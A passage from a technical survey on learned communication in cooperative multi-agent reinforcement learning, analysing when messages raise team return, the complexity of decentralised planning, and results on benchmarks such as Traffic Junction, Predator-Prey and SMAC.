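Agent 1 holds a bit $x_1$ and agent 2 holds a bit $x_2$, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Agent 2 names a bit, and the team earns 1 if that bit equals the exclusive-or of $x_1$ and $x_2$, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match.

Suppose $x_2 = 1$. The right answer is 1 if $x_1 = 0$ and 0 if $x_1 = 1$. These cases are equally likely, so without a message agent 2 is right half the time whatever it answers, and the best return is 0.5. If agent 1 can send one bit, it sends $x_1$, agent 2 works out the answer, and the return is 1.0. The value of communication is therefore 0.5.

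If the channel flips the bit 10% of the time, agent 2 is right 90% of the time, so the return is 0.9 and $\Delta$ falls to 0.4. At a flip rate of 50%, the message does not raise the return at all.

If the team instead earns 1 when agent 2 names its own bit, agent 2 can always do so. The best return is then 1.0 with or without a channel, so $\Delta = 0$. Agent 2 still learns something new from the message, but this information can't raise the best return.

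Trained agents can do worse with messages than without, because training may not find the best policy. In the exclusive-or game, suppose agent 1 sends the opposite of its bit and agent 2 assumes every message is agent 1's true bit. Every answer is then wrong, and the return is 0, compared with the 0.5 the team can get without messages. Training can also stall at a return of 0.5 if agent 1 always sends 0 and agent 2 ignores the message, because neither agent can raise the return by changing its rule alone.

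Bhatt and Buro (2021), in *Inference-based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-agent Communication*, found that decentralised learners in small signalling games can settle on suboptimal policies. When they made the sender always choose the message that best helps the receiver infer the sender's observation, nearly all runs reached the optimum. The games hadn't changed, so the earlier shortfall came from learning. In the junction test by Guan and colleagues, cars with a wider view learned worse policies. A wider view can't lower the best possible return, so that shortfall also came from learning.

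### When a message has a price

Sending a message may use bandwidth, energy or time. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) defines the team's objective as total reward minus total communication cost. Suppose each message in the exclusive-or game subtracts $c$ from the team's return. If agent 1 always sends its bit, the team earns $1 - c$, which is more than it earns without messages if $c$ is below 0.5.

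Agent 1 can do better by sending a message only when $x_1 = 1$, with agent 2 treating silence as a 0. The answers are still always right, but agent 1 sends a message only half the time, so the team earns $1 - c/2$. This beats never sending whenever $c < 1$. At $c = 0.6$, always sending earns 0.4, never sending earns 0.5, and the selective rule earns 0.7. However, agent 2 must be able to trust that silence is deliberate. If the channel loses a tenth of all messages, the selective rule earns only $0.95 - c/2$.

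Becker, Carlin and colleagues (2009), in *Analyzing Myopic Approaches for Multi-Agent Communication*, give a formula for one agent deciding whether to speak at one moment:

$$\text{VoC} = \sum_{s_j} P(s_j)\,\big[V^*(s_i,s_j) - C - V(s_i,s_j)\big]$$

$s_i$ is the agent's situation and $P(s_j)$ is its belief about its teammate's situation. $V$ is the value of continuing the current plan, $V^*$ is the value after both agents exchange what they know and replan, and $C$ is the penalty for the exchange. Unlike $\Delta$, this quantity already has $C$ subtracted, and it can be negative.

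In one of their examples, a rover finds rock of class A or class B with equal probability. The team earns 10 if a second rover collects the same class, and smaller rewards bring the total to 12 with a match and 2 without one. Without a message, the second rover plans for class A, so the team earns 7 on average. If the first rover finds class B, telling the second rover is worth $10 - C$. The second rover doesn't know what the first has found, so it expects an exchange to be worth only $5 - C$.

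If each rover applies the formula separately, the second one asks whenever $C$ is below 5, and half of those exchanges are unnecessary. The team then earns $12 - C$. If only the first rover speaks, and only after finding a B, the team earns $12 - C/2$. At $C = 4$, the team earns 8 in the first case and 10 in the second. A team that applies the formula separately even does better when $C$ rises past 5, because the second rover stops asking.

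When sending messages carries a penalty, communicating can do worse than silence. In another example from Becker and colleagues, each agent counts the benefit of the same shared situation when deciding whether to speak, and the resulting policy is worth 1 less than never communicating. If only one of them speaks, the policy is worth 2 more than silence. They also found cases where an agent should wait a step before speaking, because one later exchange can replace two.

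For a narrower decision, whether to tell teammates that a job is done, Pynadath and Tambe analysed the rule in a teamwork system called STEAM. An agent sends the message when

$$\tau \cdot C_{mt} > C_c$$

where $\tau$ is the probability that some teammates haven't noticed, $C_{mt}$ is the cost if they carry on, and $C_c$ is the price of the message. With a 30% chance that they haven't noticed and a cost of 10, the message is worth sending at any price below 3. Pynadath and Tambe found that STEAM sends too many messages in a significant range of tasks. Their own exact rule sends the message at the right times, but the computation grows exponentially with the length of the task.

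### Four conditions for a useful message

Consider one decision by a receiver with history $h$, and let $u$ be the return that follows. For a given sending rule, a free message $m$ adds

$$\sum_m P(m\mid h)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[u\mid h,m,a]\;-\;\max_a \mathbb{E}[u\mid h,a]$$

The gain from communication is the difference between the best return the receiver can get by choosing after it reads the message and the best it can get by making the same choice for every message. This gain is above zero only if the message carries information that is missing from the receiver's own history, could change its action, arrives in time and fits within the channel's capacity.

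If agent 2 already knows $x_1$, a message containing it changes no probability in the formula, so the two terms are equal. Pynadath and Tambe similarly conclude that messages make no difference in tasks where every agent sees the full state, or where no agent observes anything and so none has anything to report. The condition also covers announcements of plans. Under optimal planning, all agents know one another's policies, so "I am going to the upper goal" tells the receiver something new only if the choice depends on something the receiver hasn't seen. Learners don't start with that knowledge, so announcements may help them even when this formula gives zero.

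A message can also carry information and still leave the best action unchanged. Suppose $x_1$ is 1 only 5% of the time and the channel flips a tenth of all bits. Agent 2 receives a 1 with probability $0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 0.14$. When it does, the probability that $x_1$ is 1 rises from 5% to $0.045/0.14 \approx 32\%$, but 0 is still the better guess. Agent 2 should therefore act as if $x_1 = 0$ whatever it receives, and the return is 0.95 with or without the channel. Measuring how much information messages carry can thus overstate how much they raise the return.

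Timing matters because many methods deliver a message one step after the agent sends it. If agent 2 must answer immediately, the message arrives too late to help. If it may wait one step and the discount factor is 0.99, it earns 0.99 by waiting, against 0.5 for guessing now. The information can also go out of date before agent 2 answers. If the environment redraws $x_1$ at random with probability 0.2 between sending and answering, the old value is still right 90% of the time, so the delay reduces accuracy as much as the noisy channel above.

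A message only has to distinguish between the sender's observations that call for different behaviour. Suppose agent 1 holds eight random bits. If agent 2's best action depends only on whether their sum is odd or even, a one-bit message is enough. If agent 2 has to repeat all eight, one bit raises its chance of success only from 1 in 256 to 2 in 256. *RGMComm* (Chen, Lan and Joe-Wong, 2023) reports nearly optimal returns with messages of a few bits, which suggests that small channels can be enough on some benchmark tasks too.

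In their 2004 paper *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) proved that no message language can beat sending plain observations if the agents' combined observations determine the state and every message costs the same. If some messages cost less than others, it may be better to send one coordinate instead of two, or only the distance to a known place.

### Memory and movement instead of messages

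The best silent team can use anything its agents find out for themselves, and this can reduce $\Delta$ to zero. Suppose agent 2 passes agent 1 early in the episode, sees $x_1$, and has to give its answer five steps later. If agent 2 has memory, it scores 1.0 without a message. If it acts only on its current observation, it scores 0.5. Letting agent 1 send the bit would add nothing in the first case and 0.5 in the second. So when the silent baseline lacks memory, a measured gain from messages may be one that a recurrent network would have produced without them.

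Memory or a fixed search pattern can also replace messages when agents have to find things. A silent pair can always succeed on Hill's grid by walking a fixed loop, so the value of communication there is zero when measured by success rate. The value is positive when measured by return, because each step carries a penalty and messages could shorten the search.

Goldman and Zilberstein describe two other ways to coordinate without a channel. Agents can base a plan on a feature that both see and neither controls, such as the weather, by agreeing beforehand to meet at one site if it is sunny and another if it isn't. They can also observe the effects of one another's actions. For example, two robots can agree to meet at one place if robot 1 sees robot 2 at location A, and at another otherwise.

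If agent 1 in the exclusive-or game can also move left or right in view of agent 2, it can signal its bit by going left for 0 and right for 1. The best return without messages then rises to 1.0, and $\Delta$ falls to 0. If going right is a detour that lowers the team's return by 0.2, signalling this way lowers it by 0.1 on average. The team then gets 0.9 without messages, and a message that carries no penalty adds 0.1. A channel is thus most useful where agents can't see each other or where signalling by movement interferes with the task.

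*Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zaiem and Bennequin, 2019) uses a larger example, the light-switch riddle, to explain why agents communicate. Each day a warden picks one of a hundred prisoners at random and takes them to a room with a light bulb. The prisoner may switch the bulb on or off, and may declare that everyone has visited the room. All the prisoners go free if the declaration is correct and die if it is wrong. They can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't talk afterwards, so they can pass information only through the bulb.

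Two learning methods, DDRQN and DIAL, have solved small versions of the riddle. In DDRQN, switching the bulb is an ordinary action that later visitors can observe, while DIAL uses its differentiable channel. With three prisoners both reached the best possible reward, and with four both usually reached 90% of it, although a considerable number of DDRQN runs failed to converge. DIAL needed about 1,000 episodes and DDRQN about 20,000, so the explicit channel sped up training here but didn't raise the return of successful runs.

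Reading a teammate's actions can be made systematic. The Bayesian Action Decoder, another method in Zaiem and Bennequin's review, gives all agents the same belief about what each of them has privately observed, and updates this belief after each action. If the acting agent's policy $\hat\pi$ maps a private observation $f$ to an action, then after agents see action $a$,

$$P(f\mid a)\;\propto\;\mathbf{1}\big[\hat\pi(f)=a\big]\,P(f)$$

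The indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the policy would have chosen $a$ after seeing $f$, and 0 otherwise. Suppose $f$ has four equally likely values, and the policy goes left for the first two and right for the others. A move to the left rules out two of the four values, so it is as informative as a one-bit message. In the card game Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own, agents trained this way developed a convention in which a hint of "red" or "yellow" strongly encourages the teammate to play its newest card.

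### How hard it is to find the best policy

Both terms of $\Delta$ are maxima over joint policies, and the silent one is extremely hard to compute in general. Deciding whether a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP has a joint policy that earns at least a given return is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, as Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper from 2000.

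NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. They have no polynomial-time algorithm, and Bernstein and colleagues expected that any algorithm would need doubly exponential time in the worst case. For a single agent with a full view, the same question is P-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. For a single agent with a partial view, it is PSPACE-complete, so it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory.

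The number of possible policies gives a sense of the difficulty. With two possible observations per step and five steps, an agent can have 62 different observation histories. If it has two actions, it has $2^{62}$ deterministic policies, and a pair of such agents has $2^{124}$ joint policies, or about $2 \times 10^{37}$.

The difficulty comes from a tiling problem used in the proof. The environment picks two squares of a large board and shows each agent only one of them, bit by bit. Each agent then names a coloured tile for its square. The team loses a point if the tiles break the rules on which tiles may lie next to each other, or if the agents name different tiles for the same square. For a board of 1,024 by 1,024, which has over a million squares, the environment needs only 40 steps to spell out both positions. Neither agent knows which square the other has, so they can avoid all losses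 only if their policies contain a valid tiling of the whole board. Deciding whether such a tiling exists is NEXP-complete.

This game would be easy if the agents could communicate freely. They could tell each other their squares and then choose two tiles that fit together, whether or not the rest of the board could be tiled.

Pynadath and Tambe proved the general version. If every agent broadcasts its observations for free, all agents have the same information, so the team can be treated as a single agent that receives every observation and chooses every action. Their results for finite horizons are below, and each problem is complete for its listed complexity class.

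| What the agents can observe | No messages | Messages at a price | Free messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the full state | P | P | P |
| All observations together determine the state | NEXP | NEXP | P |
| Part of the state stays hidden from the whole team | NEXP | NEXP | PSPACE |
| No agent observes anything | NP | NP | NP |

Messages that carry a penalty don't make the worst case easier, because the penalty may be so large that the best team never sends any. The entries also don't show the effect of team size, which matters because a single planner has to choose among all joint actions. With five moves each, two agents have 25 joint actions and ten agents have almost 10 million.

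Some silent teams are much easier to plan for. Goldman and Zilberstein showed that planning is NP-complete if the agents' observations together determine the state and neither agent's actions affect the other's state or observations. If the agents also share a single goal and all actions cost the same, it is P-complete, since each agent can take its own quickest route. In general, though, approximation may not make planning easier, since *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (2003) shows that some of the bounds on coordination hold even for approximate solutions.

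Another way around the difficulty is to plan as if agents could communicate without restriction, then limit their messages during execution. Roth (2007) computes a centralised policy in advance and lets the agents decide when to communicate and what to say as they act. This moves some of the computation from planning to execution.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that even a Dec-POMDP without communication has an exact single-agent equivalent. The states of this equivalent are probability distributions over the hidden state and the agents' histories, so the state space is huge. Working with these distributions also requires all the transition and observation probabilities, which learners usually don't know.

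Recent theoretical work studies teams that share some but not all of their information. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, divide what each agent knows into common information, which the whole team has, and private information. If nothing is private, the team faces a single-agent problem. When agents share some information and their observations are informative enough about the state, Liu and Zhang found algorithms that run in quasi-polynomial time, slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential. For teams with a shared reward, these guarantees need further assumptions about the task.

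Liu, You and Zhang extend this work to agents that also choose what to share, and they too get quasi-polynomial algorithms under certain conditions. One condition is that an agent decides whether to share based only on common information. They justify it by proving that the problem can be NP-hard if private information may influence that decision.

However, this condition can lower the return. In the exclusive-or game, agent 1 can no longer speak only when $x_1 = 1$, because that decision depends on its private bit. It must either always send or never send, so the best return is the larger of $1 - c$ and 0.5. When $c = 0.6$, the best return falls from 0.7 to 0.5, which the team could earn without messages.

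## How much do messages add on tasks built to need them?

The value of communication depends on what each agent sees, so a researcher can make it large by showing one agent something that another needs. Most early experiments on learned communication used such tasks. They are a good test of whether agents can learn a protocol at all, but the size of the gain is harder to interpret because it also depends on how much the designer hid and how well the baseline agents learned without messages.

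### The switch riddle and the digit games

Foerster and colleagues limited the light-switch riddle to six days for three prisoners and ten for four. The team earns 1 for a correct announcement that everyone has visited the room, -1 for a false one, and 0 if nobody makes an announcement. The bulb acts as a one-bit message that only the next visitor can read.

Without the bulb, a prisoner knows only the day and its own visits. The team can still average about 0.53 if the visitor on day six makes the announcement when no more than two of the previous five visits were its own. All three prisoners reach the room within six days 74% of the time, so a team that always knew who had visited would average 0.74. The bulb can close this gap. After day two, a visitor needs to know only whether one or two prisoners have been there, because a third would already have ended the game. One bit is enough for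 this, and DIAL learned such a code.

With three prisoners, RIAL and DIAL both found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes, with or without parameter sharing, and all four versions clearly beat the silent baseline. With four prisoners, DIAL with shared parameters did best, while RIAL without sharing did not beat the silent baseline. DIAL's result shows that the bulb was still useful, so RIAL's difficulty was in finding a protocol. The fourth prisoner raises the number of possible policies per agent from $4^{1092}$ to $4^{88572}$. The comparison is a little unfair to RIAL without sharing, since the silent baseline did share parameters. Foerster and colleagues average over "several runs" without saying how many.

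Their digit games leave silent agents with even less. In the colour-digit game, two agents each see a handwritten digit in red or green, send one bit, and then choose 0 or 1. An agent's reward is

$$r = 2(-1)^{u + c + d'} + (-1)^{u + d + c'}$$

where $u$ is its choice, $c$ and $d$ are its own colour and digit, and $c'$ and $d'$ are its teammate's. The team receives the sum of both rewards. A silent agent doesn't know whether $d'$ is odd or even, or what $c'$ is, so both choices earn about 0 on average. If the agents tell each other whether their digits are odd or even, the team averages 4. If they send colours instead, it averages only 2. A team that saw everything would also average 4, because one choice can't always satisfy both terms and the digit term counts double. So a single bit can reach the full-observation ceiling, but there is also a convention that earns half as much, where a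 learner could get stuck.

The silent baseline stayed at zero, the best possible return without messages in this game. RIAL fluctuated around poor protocols, while DIAL did far better but needed parameter sharing to reach the best protocol. In the other game, each agent sees a grey digit, sends one bit per step for five steps, and then names its teammate's digit. The last bit arrives too late to use, so the agents have four bits to encode ten possible digits. DIAL learned a binary code for the digits, and RIAL failed to learn. Messages can raise returns substantially in both games, but only DIAL achieved that gain.

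A poorly trained silent baseline can also exaggerate the value of messages. In a game by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, the environment draws five agents from a pool of 500, and each must pull a different one of five levers while knowing only its own number. CommNet agents trained by reinforcement learning covered 94% of the levers on average, and silent agents covered 59%. But agents that pick levers at random would average 67%, about the best a silent team can do. Messages therefore add about 27 points here, and the other 8 points of the reported gap come from the baseline's poor training.

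### Traffic Junction

Traffic Junction, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in the same paper, became the standard test. Cars enter a 14 × 14 grid from four directions, with up to ten on the grid at a time. Each follows a fixed route through a crossing, and at every step it either moves one cell or brakes. Each collision reduces the team's reward by 10. To discourage waiting, each car also adds a small penalty that grows with the time since it arrived. An episode succeeds if no cars collide within 40 steps.

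How much the cars gain from messages depends on what they can see. A car that sees the 3 × 3 block around it notices another car just before they meet, and the two can avoid a collision by following a fixed right-of-way rule. A car that sees only its own cell can avoid others only by luck. Singh and colleagues removed all vision so that the task couldn't be solved without communication, and *MUTE* (2026) still uses versions without vision.

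The table gives success rates in percent. Each figure is an average of five runs.

| Study | Version | Cells a car sees | Best silent team | CommNet | Best team with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues | Standard, up to 10 cars | 3 × 3 | 90.6 | 98.4 | 98.4 (CommNet) |
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues | Hard, four junctions | 3 × 3 | 73.1 | 77.5 | 78.9 (CommNet, nearby cars only) |
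| Singh and colleagues | Easy, up to 5 cars | Own cell | 30.2 | 93.0 | 93.0 (CommNet and IC3Net) |
| Singh and colleagues | Medium | Own cell | 3.4 | 54.3 | 89.3 (IC3Net) |
| Singh and colleagues | Hard, up to 20 cars | Own cell | 47.0 | 50.2 | 72.4 (IC3Net) |
| Das and colleagues | Easy, up to 5 cars | 3 × 3 | 84.9 | 99.7 | 99.9 (TarMAC) |
| Das and colleagues | Hard, up to 20 cars | 3 × 3 | 74.1 | 78.9 | 97.1 (TarMAC, two rounds) |

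Messages add about 6 to 86 points, depending on the version. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues varied the cars' vision range within one experiment, the advantage of messages grew as the cars saw less. On their standard task, messages helped less when the agents had memory. With simple feedforward networks, the silent team failed in 20.6% of episodes and CommNet in 2.2%, a gain of about 18 points. With LSTMs, which carry information from step to step, the rates were 9.4% and 1.6%, a gain of about 8 points.

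The silent teams of Singh and colleagues did far better on the hard version than on the medium one because the hard version has less traffic. By the end of training, cars arrive at each of the four medium entrances with probability 0.2 per step, or about 0.8 cars per step in all. The hard version has eight entrances, each with an arrival probability of only 0.05, so about 0.4 cars arrive per step and spread over a larger grid. Fewer cars meet, and more episodes succeed by luck. Singh and colleagues explain their silent results the same way. The hard version has a bigger map with more routes, but that doesn't mean its cars need messages more.

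A working channel doesn't guarantee a gain either. CommNet and one of the silent baselines in Singh's study both learned from a team reward, so comparing them is fair. CommNet was 51 points ahead on the medium version but only 3 points ahead on the hard one, which is within the spread between runs. IC3Net and the other silent baseline both learned from individual rewards, and IC3Net was 37 points ahead on the hard version. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tested a team that communicated by choosing discrete symbols as actions. With LSTMs, it failed in 8.4% of episodes, hardly better than the 9.4% for a silent team. CommNet failed in only 1.6% on the same task, which shows that communication could help much more.

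Scores for the same method don't carry over well between papers. Without vision, CommNet succeeded about 90% of the time on the standard junction in its original paper but 54.3% on Singh's medium version, which has the same grid size. Differences in inputs, arrival rates or training schedule may explain the gap. A new method's lead over a CommNet score from another paper would be weak evidence that the new method is better.

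### Searching for prey

In Singh and colleagues' version of Predator-Prey, several predators must each find and reach one prey that never moves. The episode ends when all of them have reached it or time runs out. Messages help because the first predator to find the prey can tell the others where to go.

A silent predator has to search for itself, and it may not have time. On the 20 × 20 grid it sees a 3 × 3 block, so each move reveals at most three new cells. Seeing all 400 cells takes at least 131 moves, and the episode lasts only 80 steps. Here are the average steps per episode, where fewer is better:

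| Grid and team | Silent, team reward | CommNet, team reward | Silent, individual rewards | IC3Net, individual rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5, 3 predators | 16.4 | 9.1 | 16.5 | 8.9 |
| 10 × 10, 5 predators | 28.0 | 13.1 | 28.1 | 13.0 |
| 20 × 20, 10 predators | 77.4 | 76.5 | 75.0 | 52.4 |

On the smaller grids, messages roughly halve the number of steps the search takes. On the largest grid, where the agents have the most to tell each other, CommNet gains almost nothing from them. IC3Net takes 52.4 steps on that grid, which Das and colleagues cut to 41.7 by adding TarMAC's attention and to 35.6 by also adding a second round of messages, averaged over three runs.

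The gain from communication depends on the reward as well as the grid. In the results above, a predator on the prey earns the same however many teammates join it. Singh and colleagues also ran a cooperative version, in which the reward grows with the number of predators on the prey. In that version, CommNet reached an average reward of 19.99 on the largest grid, against 4.99 for the silent team with the same kind of reward. The map and method are the same as in the last row of the table, but communication now seems to quadruple the average reward.

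Messages can also make a search worse. In a StarCraft version of this task, ten medics look for one enemy unit on a 50 × 50 map. Silent teams succeeded in 18.0% of episodes with team rewards and 35.4% with individual rewards. CommNet succeeded in 9.2%, half the rate of the silent team with team rewards, while IC3Net succeeded in 64.2%, with a wide spread between runs. Singh and colleagues suggest that CommNet agents learned to gather in one place and then explore together, which covers ground slowly.

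Other tasks called "Predator-Prey" pose different problems. In *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020), three prey move faster than the predators, so predators that have found one must keep coordinating to surround it, and sending its location once is not enough. A "Predator-Prey" result is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also describes the prey.

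Das and colleagues' navigation tests vary the need for messages more gradually. Four agents search an image for coloured shapes, each seeing a 5 × 5 patch. When all four look for red in a 30 × 30 image, silent agents succeed 95.3% of the time and TarMAC agents 99.8%. When they have three different colours to find between them in a 50 × 50 image, the rates are 69.1% and 85.8%. Agents in the second task are more likely to pass something that only a teammate needs, so they have more to report. When four agents looked for a fireplace in a simulated house, messages raised success only from 62.1% to 68.9% but cut the average number of steps from 186.5 to 82.5, so their main benefit was saving time.

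### Hallway

Wang and colleagues tested NDQ on a task called Hallway. Two agents start at random places in separate corridors that lead to the same goal. Each sees only its own position, and the team scores only if both reach the goal at the same step. To arrive together, they seem to need to tell each other how far they have to go.

But the agents are allowed to stand still, so a pair that can count steps has another solution that needs no messages. If neither starts more than ten cells away, both can arrive on step ten, each waiting until its remaining distance equals the remaining time. An agent without memory or a clock couldn't do this, and a learner might never discover it, because it earns a reward only if both agents adopt the same timetable.

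Wang and colleagues compared NDQ with silent QMIX, TarMAC and a combination of QMIX and TarMAC over five seeds. A lead over silent QMIX on Hallway would show that a communication protocol is easier to learn than a timetable, but not that the task requires messages, although researchers often use it as evidence of that.

### Junction results since 2025

Recent work on Traffic Junction mostly compares communication methods with each other. *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and Zhong, 2025) tested five methods with five cars. With one round of messages, success rates ranged from 72% for CommNet to 96% for GA-Comm, which uses attention to choose which cars to listen to. TarMAC reached 79%. A second round raised CommNet to 99% and TarMAC to 97% but hardly changed GA-Comm or IC3Net.

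Zhang and colleagues then kept one round and added two penalties to the training loss, one for messages with high entropy and one for messages that resemble those of other agents. All five methods ended between 95% and 100%. So the training objective affected the first set of scores at least as much as the limits of a single round did. They include no silent team and don't give the number of seeds, which matters because most of the final scores lie within five points of each other.

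*Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol* (2026) also compares one and two rounds of communication for five established methods. A second round generally raised final success, but for GA-Comm it improved only sample efficiency, with success reaching about the same final level earlier, by around epoch 200.

*SCALE-COMM* (2026) reports over 99% success on the junction in under 100 learning steps. All four of its comparison methods also communicate, so the result shows a better way to train a channel but not how much communicating improves on not communicating. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (Canesse, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) examines how small messages can get on benchmarks where it describes communication as essential, including a junction without vision. In its method, SLIM, the agent's own observation reaches its policy by a separate path, so shortening messages doesn't also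 compress the information the agent already has. The paper reports only a marginal loss as bandwidth falls.

Studies of channel design can reasonably leave out a team that doesn't communicate, since a car without vision has little chance without a channel. But several methods score near 100% on the five-car junction, so it can no longer separate good protocols from very good ones. The scores also don't help someone with a new task decide whether to add a channel.

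### Agents that share no parameters

Most of these successes rely on parameter sharing, gradients passed between agents, or both. Pina and colleagues (2024) asked whether independent Q-learners could communicate without either. Each of their agents has one network for its Q-values and another that turns its observations into messages.

The obvious design, in which each agent updates only its own weights from its own Q-value error, leaves the message networks at their random starting weights. Agent 1's message affects agent 2's Q-values but not agent 1's, so agent 1's error gives no gradient for its message network. Agent 2's error would give one, but agent 2 can't update agent 1's weights. Teams that share parameters avoid this problem.

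Pina and colleagues made two changes. Each agent also reads its own message $m_i$, so that its value becomes

$$Q_i(\tau_i, m_{-i}, m_i, a_i)$$

where $\tau_i$ is its history and $m_{-i}$ are the messages from the others. The agents also treat incoming messages as fixed inputs and send no gradient back through them. Agent 1's error now reaches its own message network through $m_1$, and every network gets exactly one update.

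However, the sender learns to write messages that help it predict its own return, and its gradient carries no information about what the receiver needs. The sender's return can work as a training signal when the same facts matter to both agents, such as the position of a prey, but it is a poor one when only the receiver can use the information. Even a message network with random weights passes on some information, because its output varies with the observation. The study doesn't include a test with frozen message networks, which would have shown how much the two changes add.

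The experiment used the predator-prey task from the first section, on a 7 × 7 grid with randomly moving prey and three runs per setting. A capture adds 20 to the team's reward, each step subtracts 0.4, and a capture attempt by a lone predator subtracts 3. Returns stayed negative at every network size for teams without messages, but teams with messages got above zero even when they shared no parameters, and larger networks made a big difference to their returns.

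The experiment shows that independent learners can find a useful protocol without sharing weights or gradients, and that silent learners trained the same way can't make up for the lack of messages with size. The task may still be solvable without messages. A team that never catches anything loses 0.4 per step, so the silent teams' negative returns could also mean that the penalty for lone attempts taught the predators to avoid the prey. Pina and colleagues tested only independent Q-learning, and a silent team with centralised training might learn to overcome this.

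Pina and colleagues warn against adding a channel without first checking whether the task needs one, because messages barely mattered on the study's StarCraft task. In 2026, they added Traffic Junction and Lumberjacks, another cooperative grid task, to their tests of a new method because communication may matter less on some StarCraft maps. The new method did much better than the baselines on both tasks, but they argue that a method should also work where agents don't need to communicate.

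## Do messages help on general cooperative benchmarks?

Unlike Traffic Junction without vision, most benchmarks for cooperating agents weren't designed to hide what a teammate needs to know. They therefore give a better idea of what a communication channel adds on tasks that weren't chosen because they require communication. Teams that don't communicate are often hard to beat on these benchmarks, and some methods that use messages do worse than they do.

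### What the agents cannot see

The most widely used benchmark is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC). Each agent controls one unit in a battle against the game's built-in AI. The team earns reward for damage, kills and victory, and most papers report the share of battles it wins. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook et al., 2022) introduced a successor with random unit types and starting positions.

| Benchmark | Team's task | What an agent sees | What it cannot see |
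|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC | Defeat an enemy squad | Units within a radius of 9 | Units further away |
| SMACv2 | The same, with random teams and positions | Units within a range that depends on its own type | Units further away |
| Level-based foraging | Collect items, some of which need several agents at once | The whole grid or, in some versions, only nearby cells | In those versions, distant items and teammates |
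| Multi-robot warehouse | Deliver requested shelves | The 3 × 3 block around the robot | The rest of the warehouse |
| Google Research Football | Score against a scripted side | Everything, unless researchers limit its view | With a limited view, distant players |

An agent with limited sight needs messages only if a teammate sees something useful that the agent can't work out for itself, which is rare in SMAC. A unit can see to a distance of 9 but shoot only to 6, so it can already see every enemy it can attack. The two sides also start close together, so enemies are easy to find. Ellis and colleagues point out that a team can do without communication by moving into range and attacking whatever it sees.

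Warehouse robots have more information to exchange. Two robots that enter a narrow aisle from opposite ends detect each other only when they are almost touching, and one then has to back out.

### How well silent learners do

Two silent learners, IPPO and MAPPO, became standard baselines on these tasks. Both use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one round of updates can move a policy. For an action $a$ taken after history $h$, PPO maximises

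$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid h)}$$

where the advantage $A$ measures how much better the action turned out than expected. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good action that had a probability of 0.50 gains nothing more once its probability reaches 0.60. PPO can therefore reuse a batch of experience several times without moving far from the policy that collected it. IPPO estimates the expected return from the agent's own history, and MAPPO estimates it from the state of the whole environment.

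Ellis and colleagues recount that by 2022, methods without communication won nearly every battle on most SMAC maps, and independent learners did well without any central information. Communication can't raise win rates much where they are already close to 100%.

The 25-task comparison by Papoudakis and colleagues shows how much the choice of silent learner matters. These are the highest average returns over five seeds:

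| Task | Independent Q-learning | IPPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 21.2 | 19.4 | 18.2 | 16.0 |
| StarCraft, MMM2 (mixed army) | 13.7 | 11.4 | 17.8 | 18.4 |
| Foraging, 8 × 8 grid, limited sight | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Foraging, 15 × 15 grid, full sight, 4 agents | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| Warehouse, small map, 4 robots | 0.14 | 19.8 | 27.0 | 0.06 |

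On the 8 × 8 foraging grid, five of the nine silent algorithms reached 1.00, the highest possible return. Messages can't raise the final return there, although they might speed up learning.

On the larger foraging grid, every agent sees everything, so teammates have no observations worth reporting. QMIX still reached a return of only 0.15, while IPPO reached 0.98 with ten times as many training steps. If adding messages to QMIX raised its return to 0.50, this would look like a large gain from communication, but the team would still collect only about half as much as IPPO without messages.

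In *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021), Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley found that independent Q-learning with a recurrent network scored about as well as methods with centralised training on a task called Simple Reference. Without recurrence it did far worse. Each agent in this task has to reach a landmark that only its partner knows, so the agents must communicate. The learner was therefore close to RIAL, and its success is evidence that agents can learn to use messages as actions, not that they can do without messages.

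Their other cooperative task was a two-player version of Space Invaders in which both agents see the whole game. CommNet did comparatively poorly, while independent Q-learning without recurrence did well. This isn't clear evidence against messages either, because CommNet used a recurrent network, and recurrence lowered the scores of both Q-learning and MAPPO on this game.

An older experiment found that messages can hinder cooperation. Yong and Miikkulainen (2009), in *Coevolution of Role-Based Cooperation in Multiagent Systems*, evolved neural networks for three predators hunting one prey on a 100 × 100 grid whose edges wrap around. The prey moves as fast as the predators and flees from the closest one, so they can't catch it by chasing from behind and have to approach from different directions.

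Teams in which no predator knew where its teammates were consistently did better than teams in which every predator broadcast its location. Without the broadcasts, each predator evolved a fixed role and coordinated with the others through the prey's movements. Yong and Miikkulainen conclude that the messages only complicated the task.

The messages had a designed meaning, so this result doesn't show whether a learned protocol would do better. The predators also always started in the same row at the bottom left, which made it easier to settle roles in advance. Since a network can ignore extra inputs, the broadcasts couldn't have lowered the best possible performance, but they made good behaviour harder to find.

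### Whether StarCraft tests communication at all

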